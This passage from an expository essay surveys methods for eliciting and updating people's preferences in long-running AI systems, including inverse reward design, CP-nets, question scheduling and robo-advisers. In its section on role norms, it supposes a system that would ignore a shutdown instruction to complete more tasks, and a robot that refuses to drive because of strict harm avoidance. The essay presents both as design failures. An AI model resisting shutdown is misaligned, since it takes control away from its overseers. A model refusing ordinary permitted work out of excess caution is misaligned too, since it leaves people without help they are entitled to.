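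The computer scientist Craig Boutilier proposed fixing the scale by assuming that the best and worst outcomes are the same for every taste. Houlding points out that this assumption is unreasonable in many cases, for example when one taste reverses the preferences of another. In Houlding's alternative, the analyst asks the woman to compare combinations of dinners and tastes. On the original numbers, eating steak as someone who prefers steak should be as good as a gamble with a 0.75 chance of eating fish as someone who prefers fish and a 0.25 chance of eating fish as someone who prefers steak. She cannot choose her tastes, so she can never face this choice, and neither she nor the analyst can check her answer against what she does.

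### Whose evaluation to use

Even on a common scale, the system needs a rule for which utilities to use. Keeping both dishes is worth 9 if each dinner is valued by the taste she will have when she eats it. Suppose instead that she prefers fish today and values every dinner by today's taste. Keeping both is then worth only ½ × 10 + ½ × 4 = 7, because half the time her later self will choose steak. Stocking only fish is worth 10, so binding her to fish is now better than leaving her the choice, although the table and the probabilities haven't changed.

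*Preference Change* (Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues, 2015) discusses a pair of cases, devised by the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, in which neither rule gives the right answer. In the first, a man excited about a holiday can book it tonight or wait until morning, when there is an even chance that he will no longer think it worth the price. It seems wise to wait. In the second, he is at a market and believes the goods are never worth the money. He can ignore the hawkers or listen to them, with an even chance that they will talk him into buying. Here it seems wise to ignore them.

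The two decisions have the same structure and the same numbers, with 1 for getting what he wants and 0 for the alternative. If the options are valued by his present preference, acting on it at once is worth 1 and exposing it to change is worth 0.5, so he should book the holiday and ignore the hawkers. If they are valued by whatever he prefers when he makes the final choice, every option is worth 1, and the calculation gives no reason to choose one over another in either case. No rule based only on these numbers can recommend both waiting to book the holiday and refusing to listen to the hawkers.

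Cadilhac and colleagues conclude that the calculation omits a preference about what kind of person to be, since in both cases the man wants to avoid acting on impulse. A defender of the fixed model can agree and add "acted on impulse" to the outcomes. The function would then distinguish the two cases, but only because someone already judged that tonight's excitement and the hawkers' persuasion are poor guides to what the man should do. An informant can make such judgments in advance about changes she has thought of, but she makes them with the tastes she has on the day of the interview.

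## What can guide the system in situations the questions never covered?

A system that works for years will meet situations that its informant never thought of and so could not plan for. Doyle and Thomason, who had a spacecraft and a cleaning robot in mind, compared this to moving to an unfamiliar town. The newcomer has to decide where to shop and which brands to buy, and she cannot decide from habit alone because the shops and goods are different. She has to form preferences before she can revise any. Her wish to lead a good life is too general to be much help in choosing a supermarket.

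A numerical function does not form a new preference in such a case, but it still produces an answer. In an example from Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Alice is writing a function for a program that buys her flights. She wants to pay little, but would pay $5 more to avoid a stop and $3 more to avoid flying overnight. Her first version counts only the price, and the program picks a $6 flight with a stop when she would rather have a $7 nonstop one. She adds a penalty:

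score = −price − 5 × stops

The program now picks the $7 flight, and she thinks she has finished. It has never wrongly picked an overnight flight, so she forgets to penalize them. Suppose that it later has to choose between these two nonstop flights (the fares are invented):

| Flight | Score by Alice's function | Score with the missing $3 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Daytime, $9 | −9 | −9 |
| Overnight, $7 | −7 | −10 |

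The program buys the overnight flight. Leaving an attribute out has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero, so the function treats an attribute nobody asked Alice about as one she does not care about.

### General preferences applied to new cases

Generic preferences, such as preferring cheaper options to more expensive ones, can apply to flights and shops that did not exist when the person stated them. But they may hold only between options that are otherwise similar. In *CP-nets*, Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011) quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who told his wife that a round table is better than a square one. He meant that a round table is better than a square one of similar height, wood, finish and price, not that any round table is better than any square one.

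Read this way, a generic preference directly ranks two outcomes only when the attribute it mentions is their only difference. "Cheaper is better, other things equal" does not rank Alice's two flights, because they differ in more than price. A system that follows the statement strictly can detect that it has no preference between them, but only if its description of a flight includes the time of day. Otherwise the flights appear to differ only in price, and the system picks the cheaper one as before.

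Boutilier and colleagues combine such statements in a conditional-preference network, or CP-net. For each attribute, the person says which other attributes her preference depends on, and then ranks the possible values for each case. One of their examples concerns a dinner:

- Fish soup is better than vegetable soup.
- With fish soup, white wine is better than red.
- With vegetable soup, red wine is better than white.

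These statements rank all four dinners. Fish soup with white wine beats fish soup with red, by the rule for wine. Fish soup with red beats vegetable soup with red, because only the soup differs. Vegetable soup with red beats vegetable soup with white, again by the rule for wine. The ranking also makes the preferred soup more important than the preferred wine, although the diner never said so.

They then add a main course. The diner prefers meat to fish and does not want two fish courses, so vegetable soup is better with a fish main course. The rules now rank every pair of the eight possible dinners except one. Both dinners in that pair have vegetable soup, but one has meat with white wine, which is the wrong wine for the soup, and the other has fish with red wine, which is the right one. The diner has not said whether the worse main course or the wrong wine matters more.

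To find the best dinner, the system chooses the main course first, then the soup that suits it, then the wine that suits the soup. If the butcher is closed, it chooses fish, then vegetable soup and red wine, even though nobody specified that dinner. Boutilier and colleagues describe programs that display medical records in the same way. A doctor states once how the scans and notes should appear together. When a reader opens one item, the program rearranges the others around it without changing the preference network.

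This procedure is fast even for large networks. Comparing two given outcomes is harder, and a system must do this when a restaurant offers five set menus and none is the ideal dinner. *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009) notes that this problem is NP-hard even for networks without loops, so no known method is guaranteed to be fast as the networks grow.

The bigger weakness is that most practical choices involve trade-offs. A shopper who prefers near shops to distant ones, and cheap shops to expensive ones, has not said whether a bargain is worth a drive across town. Doyle and Thomason did not expect purely qualitative information to settle most decisions. Conditional-preference networks also leave out risk and sequences of decisions, which matter a great deal for a system that runs for years.

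Ordinary remarks can even contradict each other on this strict reading. Suppose someone does not mind whether his jacket is black or white, but wants his trousers to match it. He then prefers all black to a black jacket with white trousers, which he likes as much as all white. He also prefers all white to a white jacket with black trousers, which he likes as much as all black. It follows that he prefers all black to itself. He presumably meant only that he has no favourite between the two matching outfits.

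*The Local Geometry of Multiattribute Tradeoff Preferences* (McGeachie, 2007) adds rough trade-offs to the generic statements. A shopper tells a program that a $1,500 laptop running at 3 GHz is better than a $2,000 one running at 3.4 GHz, and later that weight is more important than price. The program treats each remark as a limit on how quickly utility may rise with each attribute, and builds a utility function that satisfies all these limits. If someone repainting a house says that colour is five times as important as price, utility must rise five times as fast with better colours as with better prices. A person can start with a few remarks and add more when the results look wrong. But many functions can usually satisfy the same remarks, and the program has to choose one, so it may decide a new trade-off using a number the person never gave.

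Preferences formed from general rules will sometimes need revision. Doyle and Thomason found little work on revising preferences rationally, although many researchers had studied how to revise beliefs. They suggested that economists expected preferences to change slowly, and that many people considered desires irrational or physiological, with no basis in evidence. Yet planning programs already adopt and drop some preferences for reasons, since they pursue a subgoal only while it serves a larger goal.

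A system could store reasons for the same purpose. If the woman with the grocery system wants deliveries before noon because her baby sleeps in the afternoon, the system can drop that preference when the baby stops napping. If it had stored only a weight for punctuality, it would have no basis for making that change. Reasons help less when someone simply loses her taste for coffee, because no larger goal explains the change or indicates what she would like instead.

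### The stated goal as evidence

For a machine that takes many steps, engineers usually write a reward function, which scores each step and adds up the scores. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat this function as evidence of what its designer wants, not as a definition of it. The designer chose the function with certain situations in mind, so it is good evidence about those situations but poor evidence about others.

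They assume that designers tend to state functions that work well in the training environment, where they develop and test the robot. In symbols,

P(stated | true) ∝ exp(β × R)

P(true | stated) ∝ P(stated | true) × P(true)

where "stated" is the reward function the designer wrote, "true" is a candidate for what she really wants, and ∝ means "is proportional to". R is the true reward that the stated function would earn on average in the training environment, and β measures how good she is at designing rewards. The second line is Bayes' rule.

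In an invented example, a robot learns to cross a garden. If the designer tells it to avoid the grass, it goes around on a dirt path. If she tells it to ignore the grass, it goes straight across. The table shows how much she would value each result.

| What she really wants | Robot goes round | Robot crosses the grass |
|---|---|---|
| She minds about the grass | −1 | −3 |
| She does not mind | −1 | 0 |

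She tells the robot to avoid the grass. With β = 1, the probability of that instruction is

if she minds: e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e⁻³) = 0.88

if she does not mind: e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e⁰) = 0.27

If the robot started with even odds that she minds, it should now believe she does with probability 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27) = 0.77. Suppose it also started with even odds that lava is harmless or disastrous. The garden has no lava, so every number in the table is the same either way, and the instruction leaves those odds unchanged. The robot has learned something about grass but nothing about lava, a distinction that Alice's function could not make.

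Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot act on this uncertainty by sampling functions that fit the evidence and choosing the route that does best under the least favourable of them. If it averaged the functions, it would behave as though it were certain of the average. The choice of route also depends on the baseline the robot uses. If the starting position always counts as zero, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. In their comparison, the robot did best when it measured each route against typical results from training.

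In simulated tests of the method, the training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, while the test maps also had 5 per cent lava. In the more realistic version, the robot had no lava detector. It received 50 numbers for each square, and the designer's function was fitted to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and the target. Those examples included no lava, so the function's score for lava was arbitrary, and a robot that took it literally could drive into lava. The cautious robot did so much less often. Both robots did worse when a program first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the program was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as the target. The cautious robot's inference became harder because the designer's function now applied to the labels, which did not depend on the 50 numbers in a simple way.

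Caution can make the robot miss good outcomes. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, it would avoid a giant pot of gold because gold is as unfamiliar as lava. The method also fails if none of the candidate functions comes close to the true one, and it assumes the designer's errors follow a simple pattern, though real people may make the same mistake repeatedly. Mindermann and colleagues add that the method cannot determine what Alice's program should do about overnight flights. Even a person could not work out her view of them from her dislike of stops, so their program asks her.

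The method is meant to infer one true reward function, but a function that a designer wrote three years ago is evidence of what she wanted then, and her preferences may have changed. The world also changes, so the system meets more and more things that were not in its training environment. A grocery system that avoided everything unfamiliar would keep ordering from a shrinking list of old products.

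Later researchers have extended the idea. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets designers write a separate reward function for each of several environments and combines the functions as evidence, so designers don't have to find one that works everywhere. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a system against a whole set of plausible reward functions. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) has a system learn less from rewards in situations where the reward function is likely to be wrong.

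*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies similar caution to language models. A program generates many answers to a question and returns the one with the highest estimated reward, which may simply be the one whose reward it has overestimated most. The proposed correction is

adjusted reward = estimated reward − λ × uncertainty

where λ sets the degree of caution. With λ = 1, an unfamiliar answer with an estimate of 9 and an uncertainty of 4 loses to a familiar one with an estimate of 7 and an uncertainty of 1. This protects the user from some bad surprises, but it cannot supply the preference that is missing.

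### Options left unranked

A robot that avoids both gold and lava treats missing information as a sign that an option is bad. It could instead leave the options unranked and let the person choose. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) studies when a system whose only goal is to serve a person would do this. The system can carry out a new action, keep to the usual one, or defer to the person, who may make mistakes.

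Suppose the grocery system is certain that a new product is worth 5 to the woman and her usual one is worth 3. If she picks the better product 90 per cent of the time, deferring is worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 3 = 4.8, so the system does better by acting alone. Now suppose it thinks the new product is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0. Acting alone is still worth 5, but deferring is worth

½ × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 3) + ½ × (0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0) = 6

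Benavoli and colleagues prove that a system with no uncertainty never gains by deferring to someone who sometimes errs. They also ran 1,000 simulations in which a system learned from 30 noisy choices. When it kept only a single best estimate of the person's utilities, it never deferred.

The usual way of collecting preferences makes this worse because it forces people to choose. Suppose the woman cares about animal welfare and about saving money. Free-range eggs score 8 for welfare and 2 for savings, and ordinary eggs score 3 and 6. If she gives welfare a weight of w and savings a weight of 1 − w, free-range eggs are worth 2 + 6w and ordinary eggs 6 − 3w, so she picks free-range eggs whenever w is above 4/9. The weight she gives welfare might be 0.5 one week and 0.4 the next, so she would switch back and forth, though she would never pick eggs that were worse on both counts. A system that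 assumes a single utility function will treat the switching as error, and if it is also certain of its estimate, it will stop deferring to her. Some of the switching in the kidney studies may have had the same cause.

Benavoli and colleagues therefore want to let people answer that they cannot rank two options. The system then learns a separate utility for each of the person's aims and prefers one option to another only if the first is better on all of them. With this approach, deferring to a person who makes no errors is never worse than acting alone.

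But the system still can't decide when no option is better on every aim, which will happen often. Suppose that each of two options is equally likely to be better on each of n aims, independently. The chance that one of them is better on every aim is 2 × (½)ⁿ. That is a half with two aims, but only 1 in 512 with ten, the number of attributes in Woodward-Clyde's utility function. With that many aims, a system that acted only when one option was better on all of them would refer almost every decision back to the person.

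Von Neumann and Morgenstern required a rational agent to rank the remaining options too, and the argument for this resembles the one about the stamp collector. Suppose a system ranks regular coffee above decaf but has no ranking of tea against either. It may exchange regular coffee for tea, and later tea for decaf, since neither exchange goes against its preferences. It then has a drink it ranks below the one it started with.

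Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, as others have, that agents with incomplete preferences can avoid such losses, and that rationality does not require a complete ranking. One suitable policy is never to accept anything worse than an option already given up, so the system in this example would refuse the decaf. This seems a good answer to the argument about losses, but over several years the policy can hold a person to old preferences. If regular coffee has begun to keep the woman awake, she may now want decaf, and the system would still refuse it because of an exchange it made two years earlier.

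### The norms of a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also question whether preferences should be the target at all. Their subject is AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. They criticize four assumptions that they find throughout the field:

- People act, at least roughly, to maximize a utility function.
- Rational agents maximize expected utility.
- A system serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences.
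- A system serving many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" argues that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that these preferences vary with context and over time. It accepts learned reward functions for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade their values off against one another. For anything broader, it proposes that the system meet the standards of its social role, as a good assistant would, and that the people affected negotiate those standards.

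Such standards can cover cases that the questions did not. A good travel agent would not book an overnight flight to save a client $2 without mentioning it, whatever the client had said about prices and stops. The agent does not need a utility for overnight flights to know this, and the duty remains when the client's tastes change. But role norms leave many choices open, such as whether the grocery customer should have fish or steak. There the norms require only that the system respect her wishes, and to do that it needs to know her preferences.

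Norms can also conflict. The travel agent should respect a client's instructions, keep costs down and avoid bothering the client with trivial questions, and a $2 saving on an overnight flight involves all three. A system can represent the structure of some conflicts. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) uses conditional-preference networks for duties that apply only after someone has broken another duty, such as a duty to warn the customer when a delivery will be late.

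For other conflicts, a designer might rank the norms and have the system always follow the higher-ranked one. Benavoli and colleagues recommend this for an instruction to shut down. If obeying the instruction had an ordinary weight of 100 and each completed task were worth 1, a system that could complete 101 more tasks by ignoring the instruction would ignore it. A larger weight would only raise the number of tasks needed to outweigh the instruction, so a system that runs long enough needs a strict ranking.

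They think shutdown is a suitable case because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for the consequences, as airlines do by having a pilot ready to take over from the autopilot. Norms such as being helpful or harmless are harder cases because someone has to interpret them in each situation. Strict priority also works badly under uncertainty. Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so a robot that put "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive.

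Before the robot can drive, someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable for how much benefit. Keeney asked Nair to make the same kind of trade-off, though here the people affected might negotiate it together instead of one client supplying it in an interview. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can reply that a negotiated standard has public reasons behind it and does not depend on one person's mood that day. But such a standard can still go out of date. For example, a considerate courier in 2019 handed the groceries over at the door, but by the spring of 2020 was leaving them on the step and standing well back.

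## Can the system keep asking, and how often should it?

When a system's stored preferences may be wrong or out of date, it can ask the person, just as a courier can ask a customer whether to hand over the groceries or leave them on the step. But each question takes the person's time, and people soon tire of a system that asks about everything, so the system has to work out which answers are worth an interruption.

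### What an answer is worth

Suppose a product is out of stock. The grocery system can send a similar product (option A) or leave it out and refund the money (option B). The system knows of two types of customer, with these invented utilities:

| | A: similar product | B: refund |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 10 | 2 |
| Type 2 | 0 | 9 |

The system thinks the woman is type 1 with probability 0.6. If it acts without asking,

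EU(A) = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

EU(B) = 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 9 = 4.8

so it sends the similar product. If it asks first and she answers correctly, it can choose A for type 1 and B for type 2:

EU(ask first) = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 9 = 9.6

The difference, 9.6 − 6 = 3.6, is the value of information. The system should ask if the question costs her less than that. If she answers wrongly one time in ten, the value falls to 2.76. If the shop gives no refunds, the value is zero, because the system would send the similar product whatever she said.

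*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) used this calculation to choose questions for women considering prenatal tests. The tests could detect conditions such as Down's syndrome but raised the risk of miscarriage. Doctors had commonly recommended testing to every woman over 35, although the best choice depended heavily on how a woman felt about each risk. The model had 108 outcomes, too many to ask about one by one.

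Their program starts with a probability distribution over utility functions, estimated from the answers of other women. It then repeats four steps:

1. Find the strategy with the highest expected utility, using the average utility of each outcome under the current distribution.
2. Estimate how much the woman would lose, on average, if she followed that strategy instead of the one that is best for her. The program does this by drawing many possible utility functions from the distribution.
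3. If the expected loss is below a set threshold, stop and recommend the strategy.
4. Otherwise, ask the question with the highest value of information and update the distribution.

The program asks the woman about one probability in a standard gamble and then moves on, often to a different outcome, instead of repeating the gamble until she has no preference. On average, its first question was 0.41 away from the woman's point of indifference, on a scale from 0 to 1. Questions that far from it are easier to answer than questions close to it.

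Chajewska and colleagues had utility functions from 51 pregnant women. They estimated the distribution from four fifths of these and tested the program on the rest. Depending on the mother's age, the program asked an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, and its average loss in utility was 0.01 to 0.04. In the worst case it asked 16 questions, and the largest loss was 0.28. With a stricter threshold, it asked an average of 5.9 to 9.0 questions, and its average loss was at most 0.015. The stored functions supplied the answers, so the answers never contradicted each other. A woman whose wishes were unlike those of the other 50 might need more questions.

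### Planning several questions

The program considers only one question at a time, which can make it stop too soon. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) gives an example with seven outcomes. Six of them form a ring, and the user likes two neighbouring ones, but the system does not know which two. Each liked outcome is worth about 0.95, and each of the other four in the ring about 0.05. For every neighbouring pair, one decision gives an even chance of the two outcomes. Another decision is safe and leads to the seventh outcome, worth about 0.75.

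If the system picks a pair at random, the user can expect only 0.35, so without more information the safe decision is best. Suppose it asks whether the user likes outcome 6 and the answer is yes. The liked pair is then either 5 and 6 or 6 and 1. Choosing one of these is worth

½ × 0.95 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.725

which is still less than 0.75. If the answer is no, four pairs remain and the safe decision is again best. A single question therefore has no value, and a system that looks one question ahead asks nothing. But two or three questions always identify the pair, which raises the expected utility from 0.75 to 0.95. At Boutilier's price of 0.02 per question, they cost at most 0.06.

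To plan such sequences, Boutilier treats the interview as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of sequential choice in which the true state, here the user's utility function, is hidden. At each step, the system either asks a question, which improves its information, or makes a decision, which ends the process. The value of a question includes the value of the best questions that could follow it.

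Planning this way requires much more computing. For a problem with only four outcomes, the main training took about 3.3 hours on a computer of the time. After that, the system could choose each question in a few hundredths of a second. Boutilier called the results preliminary. The approximations were loose enough that the program often got stuck in loops or asked pointless questions.

Both methods assume that the utility function is unknown but constant. Boutilier states that it "never changes" and leaves changing utilities for later work. Chajewska and colleagues mention the probability of a change in preferences only as a possible extension, which they call philosophically controversial.

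Many later methods make the same assumption. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a game in which a person and a robot both try to maximize the person's reward function, but only the person knows its parameters, which stay the same throughout. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) shows that the person may act partly to teach the robot, and that the robot does better if it interprets those actions as teaching. But once the robot is certain of the parameters, it has no reason within this model to ask what the person wants, even if that later changes.

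*Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation* (Chen, Liu and Xu, 2026) describes a system that keeps every utility curve that fits the person's answers so far. It then asks about the amount of money whose utility is most uncertain. For example, if the utility of $500 could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8, the system asks the person to choose between $500 for certain and a 0.6 chance of the best amount. Either answer halves the range. Chen and colleagues prove that the set of curves eventually shrinks to the true one, provided the person's curve does not change during the questioning.

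Suppose the woman says that $500 is worth more than 0.6 to her, but a year later it is worth only 0.5. Her new curve is no longer in the set, and further questions within the remaining range cannot restore it. The system has to discard or weaken the old answer first.

### When answers go out of date

The system can allow for change by treating each answer as evidence that weakens over time. Suppose the woman has just said that she is type 1, and that from then on she has a 10 per cent chance of switching type in each period. The probability that she is type 1 after t periods is

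p = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8^t

The probability p that the customer is type 1 starts at 1 and falls towards 0.5. Unless the system asks again, its best choice for the first twelve periods is to keep sending similar products. Asking helps if she has become type 2, because a refund is then worth 9 more to her than a similar product. The expected gain from asking, in that period alone, is therefore 9 × (1 − p).

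| Periods since she answered | Probability that she is type 1 | One period's gain from asking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 1.62 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 2.20 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 2.66 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 3.03 |

If a question costs 3, the system first asks again in period 5.

That rule waits too long, because a new answer also helps in the periods that follow. Suppose instead that the system asks on a fixed schedule. A wrong choice costs 9 if she is type 2 and 8 if she is type 1, and over the long run she is each type half the time. Adding the cost of the questions to the average cost of wrong choices gives these totals:

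| How often the system asks | Average cost per period |
|---|---|
| Every period | 3.00 |
| Every 2 periods | 1.93 |
| Every 3 periods | 1.79 |
| Every 4 periods | 1.86 |
| Every 5 periods | 1.99 |
| Every 10 periods | 2.65 |
| Never | 4.00 |

Asking every three periods is best. If her chance of switching in each period were five times smaller, at 2 per cent, the best interval would only double, to six periods. A rough estimate of how often people's preferences change may therefore be good enough to set a schedule, which helps because studies have trouble separating change from noise.

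### Answers that serve later tasks

An assistant that books flights one week and restaurants the next may use a given preference only occasionally. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, October 2026) gives an example in which asking about a seat preference carries a penalty of 0.15 and each use of the answer gains 0.05. A system that considers only the current task never asks, because the gain is smaller than the penalty, even though the answer would gain 0.20 over four flights.

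Their program estimates how much an answer would improve the assistant's choices in sample tasks of each kind. It multiplies each improvement by the number of such tasks it expects, then subtracts the cost of asking and a cost for disclosing personal information. Wang and colleagues tested it on 180 synthetic users, each with 27 attributes, about half of which were hidden from the program at the start. These are the average results over ten tasks:

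| Policy | Questions asked | Utility from the tasks | Utility after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask nothing | 0 | 6.29 | 6.29 |
| Ask everything | 13.5 | 7.26 | 4.92 |
| Consider only the current task | 2.0 | 6.85 | 6.66 |
| Count later tasks too | 3.7 | 7.11 | 6.76 |
| Ideal policy, given the hidden answers and future tasks | 2.1 | 7.27 | 7.06 |

Asking everything led to good choices, but the burden of so many questions made it worse overall than asking nothing. Taking later tasks into account scored about 0.09 higher than considering only the current task, but the difference was not quite statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.06).

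The new policy's advantage was larger where the theory predicts it, for preferences that are worth asking about over many tasks but not for any single one. Over 20 tasks, these made up 34.4 per cent of the missing preferences worth asking about. The new policy obtained 80.3 per cent of them, while the policy that considered only the current task obtained 5.1 per cent. Among the 120 users with such preferences, the new policy gained 0.263 in net utility.

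The ideal policy obtained only 44.9 per cent of them, so the new one was still asking too much. The ideal policy also never needed to ask before the first task that used the answer. The benefit seems to come from counting all the later uses when deciding whether to ask, and the system can often wait until the subject comes up. Predicting which tasks a user would bring did not help either, since the program did just as well when it assumed all kinds of task were equally likely.

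The synthetic users never changed their minds, and Wang and colleagues list outdated answers among the limitations. Change would make some questions less worthwhile. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the seat preference changes between one flight and the next, and that an outdated answer is worth nothing. Over four flights, asking once gains

0.05 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512) = 0.148

which is slightly less than the cost of 0.15. A preference that changes often may therefore not be worth asking about, even if the system will use it repeatedly.

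### An adviser that can ask too often

Asking more often adds to the burden of elicitation, and in some fields it also produces worse answers. Robo-advisers are automated investment managers that usually give each client a questionnaire about risk and invest based on the answers. Most hold the trade-off between risk and return constant until the client's profile changes. *Personalized Robo-Advising* (Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou, 2019) studies an adviser that models how the client's attitude to risk changes and contacts the client at regular intervals to correct the model.

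At each step, the adviser chooses investments to maximize

expected return − (γ / 2) × variance of return

where γ is the client's risk aversion. For a single period, the best share to hold in stocks is

share in stocks = expected return above the safe rate / (γ × variance)

If stocks are expected to return 10 per cent more than the safe rate, with a volatility of 20 per cent (a variance of 0.04), a client with γ = 5 should hold 0.10 / (5 × 0.04) = 50 per cent in stocks.

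In the model, a client's risk aversion is the product of three factors:

- Age, which usually makes people more cautious.
- Personal circumstances, which change at random, for instance when the client's income changes.
- The state of the economy, since people are more cautious in recessions.

The adviser can follow age and the economy without help. It learns about personal circumstances only from the client, whose reports depend partly on how the stock market has been doing:

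reported risk aversion = true risk aversion × e^(−β × r)

Here r is the average monthly amount by which stocks have beaten expectations since the last contact, and β is the strength of the client's reaction. Suppose β is 4 and γ is 5. If stocks have beaten expectations by 5 percentage points a month, the client reports 4.1, and the adviser would hold 61 per cent in stocks. If stocks have fallen short by the same amount, the client reports 6.1, and the share would be 41 per cent. The error lasts until the next contact, because the adviser adjusts the last report only for age and the economy.

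Waiting longer between contacts reduces this bias, since good and bad months tend to cancel out. But it also leaves more time for the client's circumstances to change unnoticed. Capponi and colleagues approximate the combined error by

error ≈ 0.8 × [(1 − q) × b/√φ + q × √(b²/φ + s²)]

where

- φ is the number of months between contacts
- b is β times the monthly volatility of stocks
- s is the typical size of a personal change
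- q is the average chance that a personal change has happened since the last contact, equal to its monthly chance times (φ − 1) / 2.

The error is the average percentage by which the adviser misjudges the client's tolerance for risk, which is roughly the percentage error in the share held in stocks. With values from their examples (β = 4, a yearly volatility of 20 per cent, s = 0.64 and a 5 per cent chance of a personal change each month), the formula gives:

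| Months between contacts | Average error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18.4% |
| 2 | 14.0% |
| 3 | 12.7% |
| 4 | 12.4% |
| 6 | 13.0% |
| 12 | 18.0% |

Contacting clients every four months is best, and monthly contact is about as bad as yearly contact. Capponi and colleagues prove that this approximate error has a single minimum whenever clients are biased and their circumstances can change. The best interval is longer when clients are more biased or markets are more volatile, and shorter when personal changes are larger or more frequent. The adviser should ask at every step if the client has no bias, and never again after the first interview if the client's circumstances don't change.

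They also expect contacting clients on a regular schedule to work better than contacting them in response to market events, because event-driven reports would come mostly after extreme gains or losses, when clients are most biased.

The adviser can also plan for changes in risk aversion before they happen. Good returns tend to make clients bolder, so they hold more stocks afterwards, and bad returns have the opposite effect. This makes the client's final wealth more variable. The adviser should therefore hold fewer stocks from the start than it would for a client whose risk aversion did not change with the market.

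The weakest part of the model is its division between bias and real change. Capponi and colleagues treat a client's reaction to recent returns as bias because those returns do not help to predict future ones once the state of the economy is known. But someone who has just lost a third of their savings for the first time may have learned how much they hate losing money. Like the banana buyer, they would have discovered something about their own tastes, and would have a good reason to report a higher risk aversion. The model would count that increase as bias, as would the suggested method for measuring β, which uses the changes investors make to their portfolios after the market moves.

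By contrast, the model treats greater caution in a recession as genuine, but Capponi and colleagues still question whether the adviser should act on it. Stocks have tended to offer the most expected return for their risk during recessions. In ten-year simulations, clients who cut their stocks from 60 per cent of the portfolio to 42 per cent in recessions earned an average of 5.3 per cent a year. Those who stayed at 60 per cent earned 6.1 per cent, with somewhat more variable results. Capponi and colleagues suggest that the adviser show clients such figures and encourage them to keep a fixed mix.

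### What robo-advisers do in practice

Wealthfront, one of the first robo-advisers, has for years discouraged clients from changing their risk scores often. Its *The Right and Wrong Reasons to Change Your Risk Tolerance* (2014) reports that the company's software limited clients to one change per month, and that the company encouraged people who attempted more than three in a year to try another investment manager. Few clients changed their scores because of the market, but those who did tended to raise them when stocks rose and lower them when stocks fell, as Capponi and colleagues assume in their model.

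Wealthfront considered a major life event or a large change in income or wealth a good reason for a new score. It thought the effect of age was slow enough to review every five years or so.

In 2026, Wealthfront was still discouraging frequent changes, but its explanation of risk scores did not mention a monthly limit. It advised clients to update their income and savings once a year. Otherwise, a client's target mix of investments stays the same unless the client changes it or Wealthfront revises its portfolios. Clients can raise or lower the score themselves, according to Wealthfront's *How do I change my risk level for my Automated Investing Account?*

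Revolut, a financial technology company, lets robo-advisor clients switch only to a portfolio with less risk than the recommended one (*Change my portfolio and risk level in Robo-Advisor account*). This keeps clients from taking more risk than recommended after a good year in the market, but not from selling stocks in a panic after a bad one.

### Noticing a change between questions

A system that observes a person's choices can compare each one with the choice predicted from the stored preferences and ask again if too many predictions fail, so it doesn't have to rely on a schedule.

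Suppose the grocery system normally predicts 90 per cent of the woman's choices. It checks them in weekly batches of ten and raises an alarm if enough of them are surprising. Suppose also that after a real change of preference it would predict only half of her choices. The right threshold depends on how many false alarms she will put up with:

| Surprises needed for an alarm | False alarms expected in three years | Chance of noticing a real change in the first week |
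|---|---|---|
| 3 out of 10 | 11 | 95% |
| 4 out of 10 | 2 | 83% |
| 5 out of 10 | 0.3 | 62% |

These figures assume that her surprising choices are independent. If she sometimes shops while tired, they will cluster and false alarms will be more common. The threshold also has to suit the person, since response noise varies a great deal from person to person. For someone whose choices the system can predict only 80 per cent of the time, requiring four surprises would produce about 19 false alarms in three years instead of two.

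An alarm signals that the predictions have become worse, but not why. If the system relearned her preferences automatically, it would treat a broken coffee machine as a change of taste, so asking her is safer. Keswani and colleagues likewise recommend that future systems ask people for the reasons behind their choices and for feedback on the system's goals.

*AskStream* (2026) tests whether AI models can ask such questions while watching a video. At each point, the model can wait, ask or answer. In one kind of task, the stored preference is outdated or conflicts with the user's request, and the model should ask about that preference rather than have the user restate everything. The question also has to be useful. If every cup in view is blue, asking whether the user still prefers blue cups does not help the model pick one.

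A well-chosen question can also improve later decisions. *EgoVeil* (2026) describes a system that judges what is private in videos from wearable cameras, a judgement on which people differ. In one experiment, the system could ask the user to confirm 5 per cent of its decisions. When it chose these with a rule meant to find its likely mistakes, the answers improved its later decisions more than the same number of answers chosen another way. The researchers simulated the confirmations from existing annotations, so the experiment did not measure how users would feel about being interrupted.

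### Learning without asking

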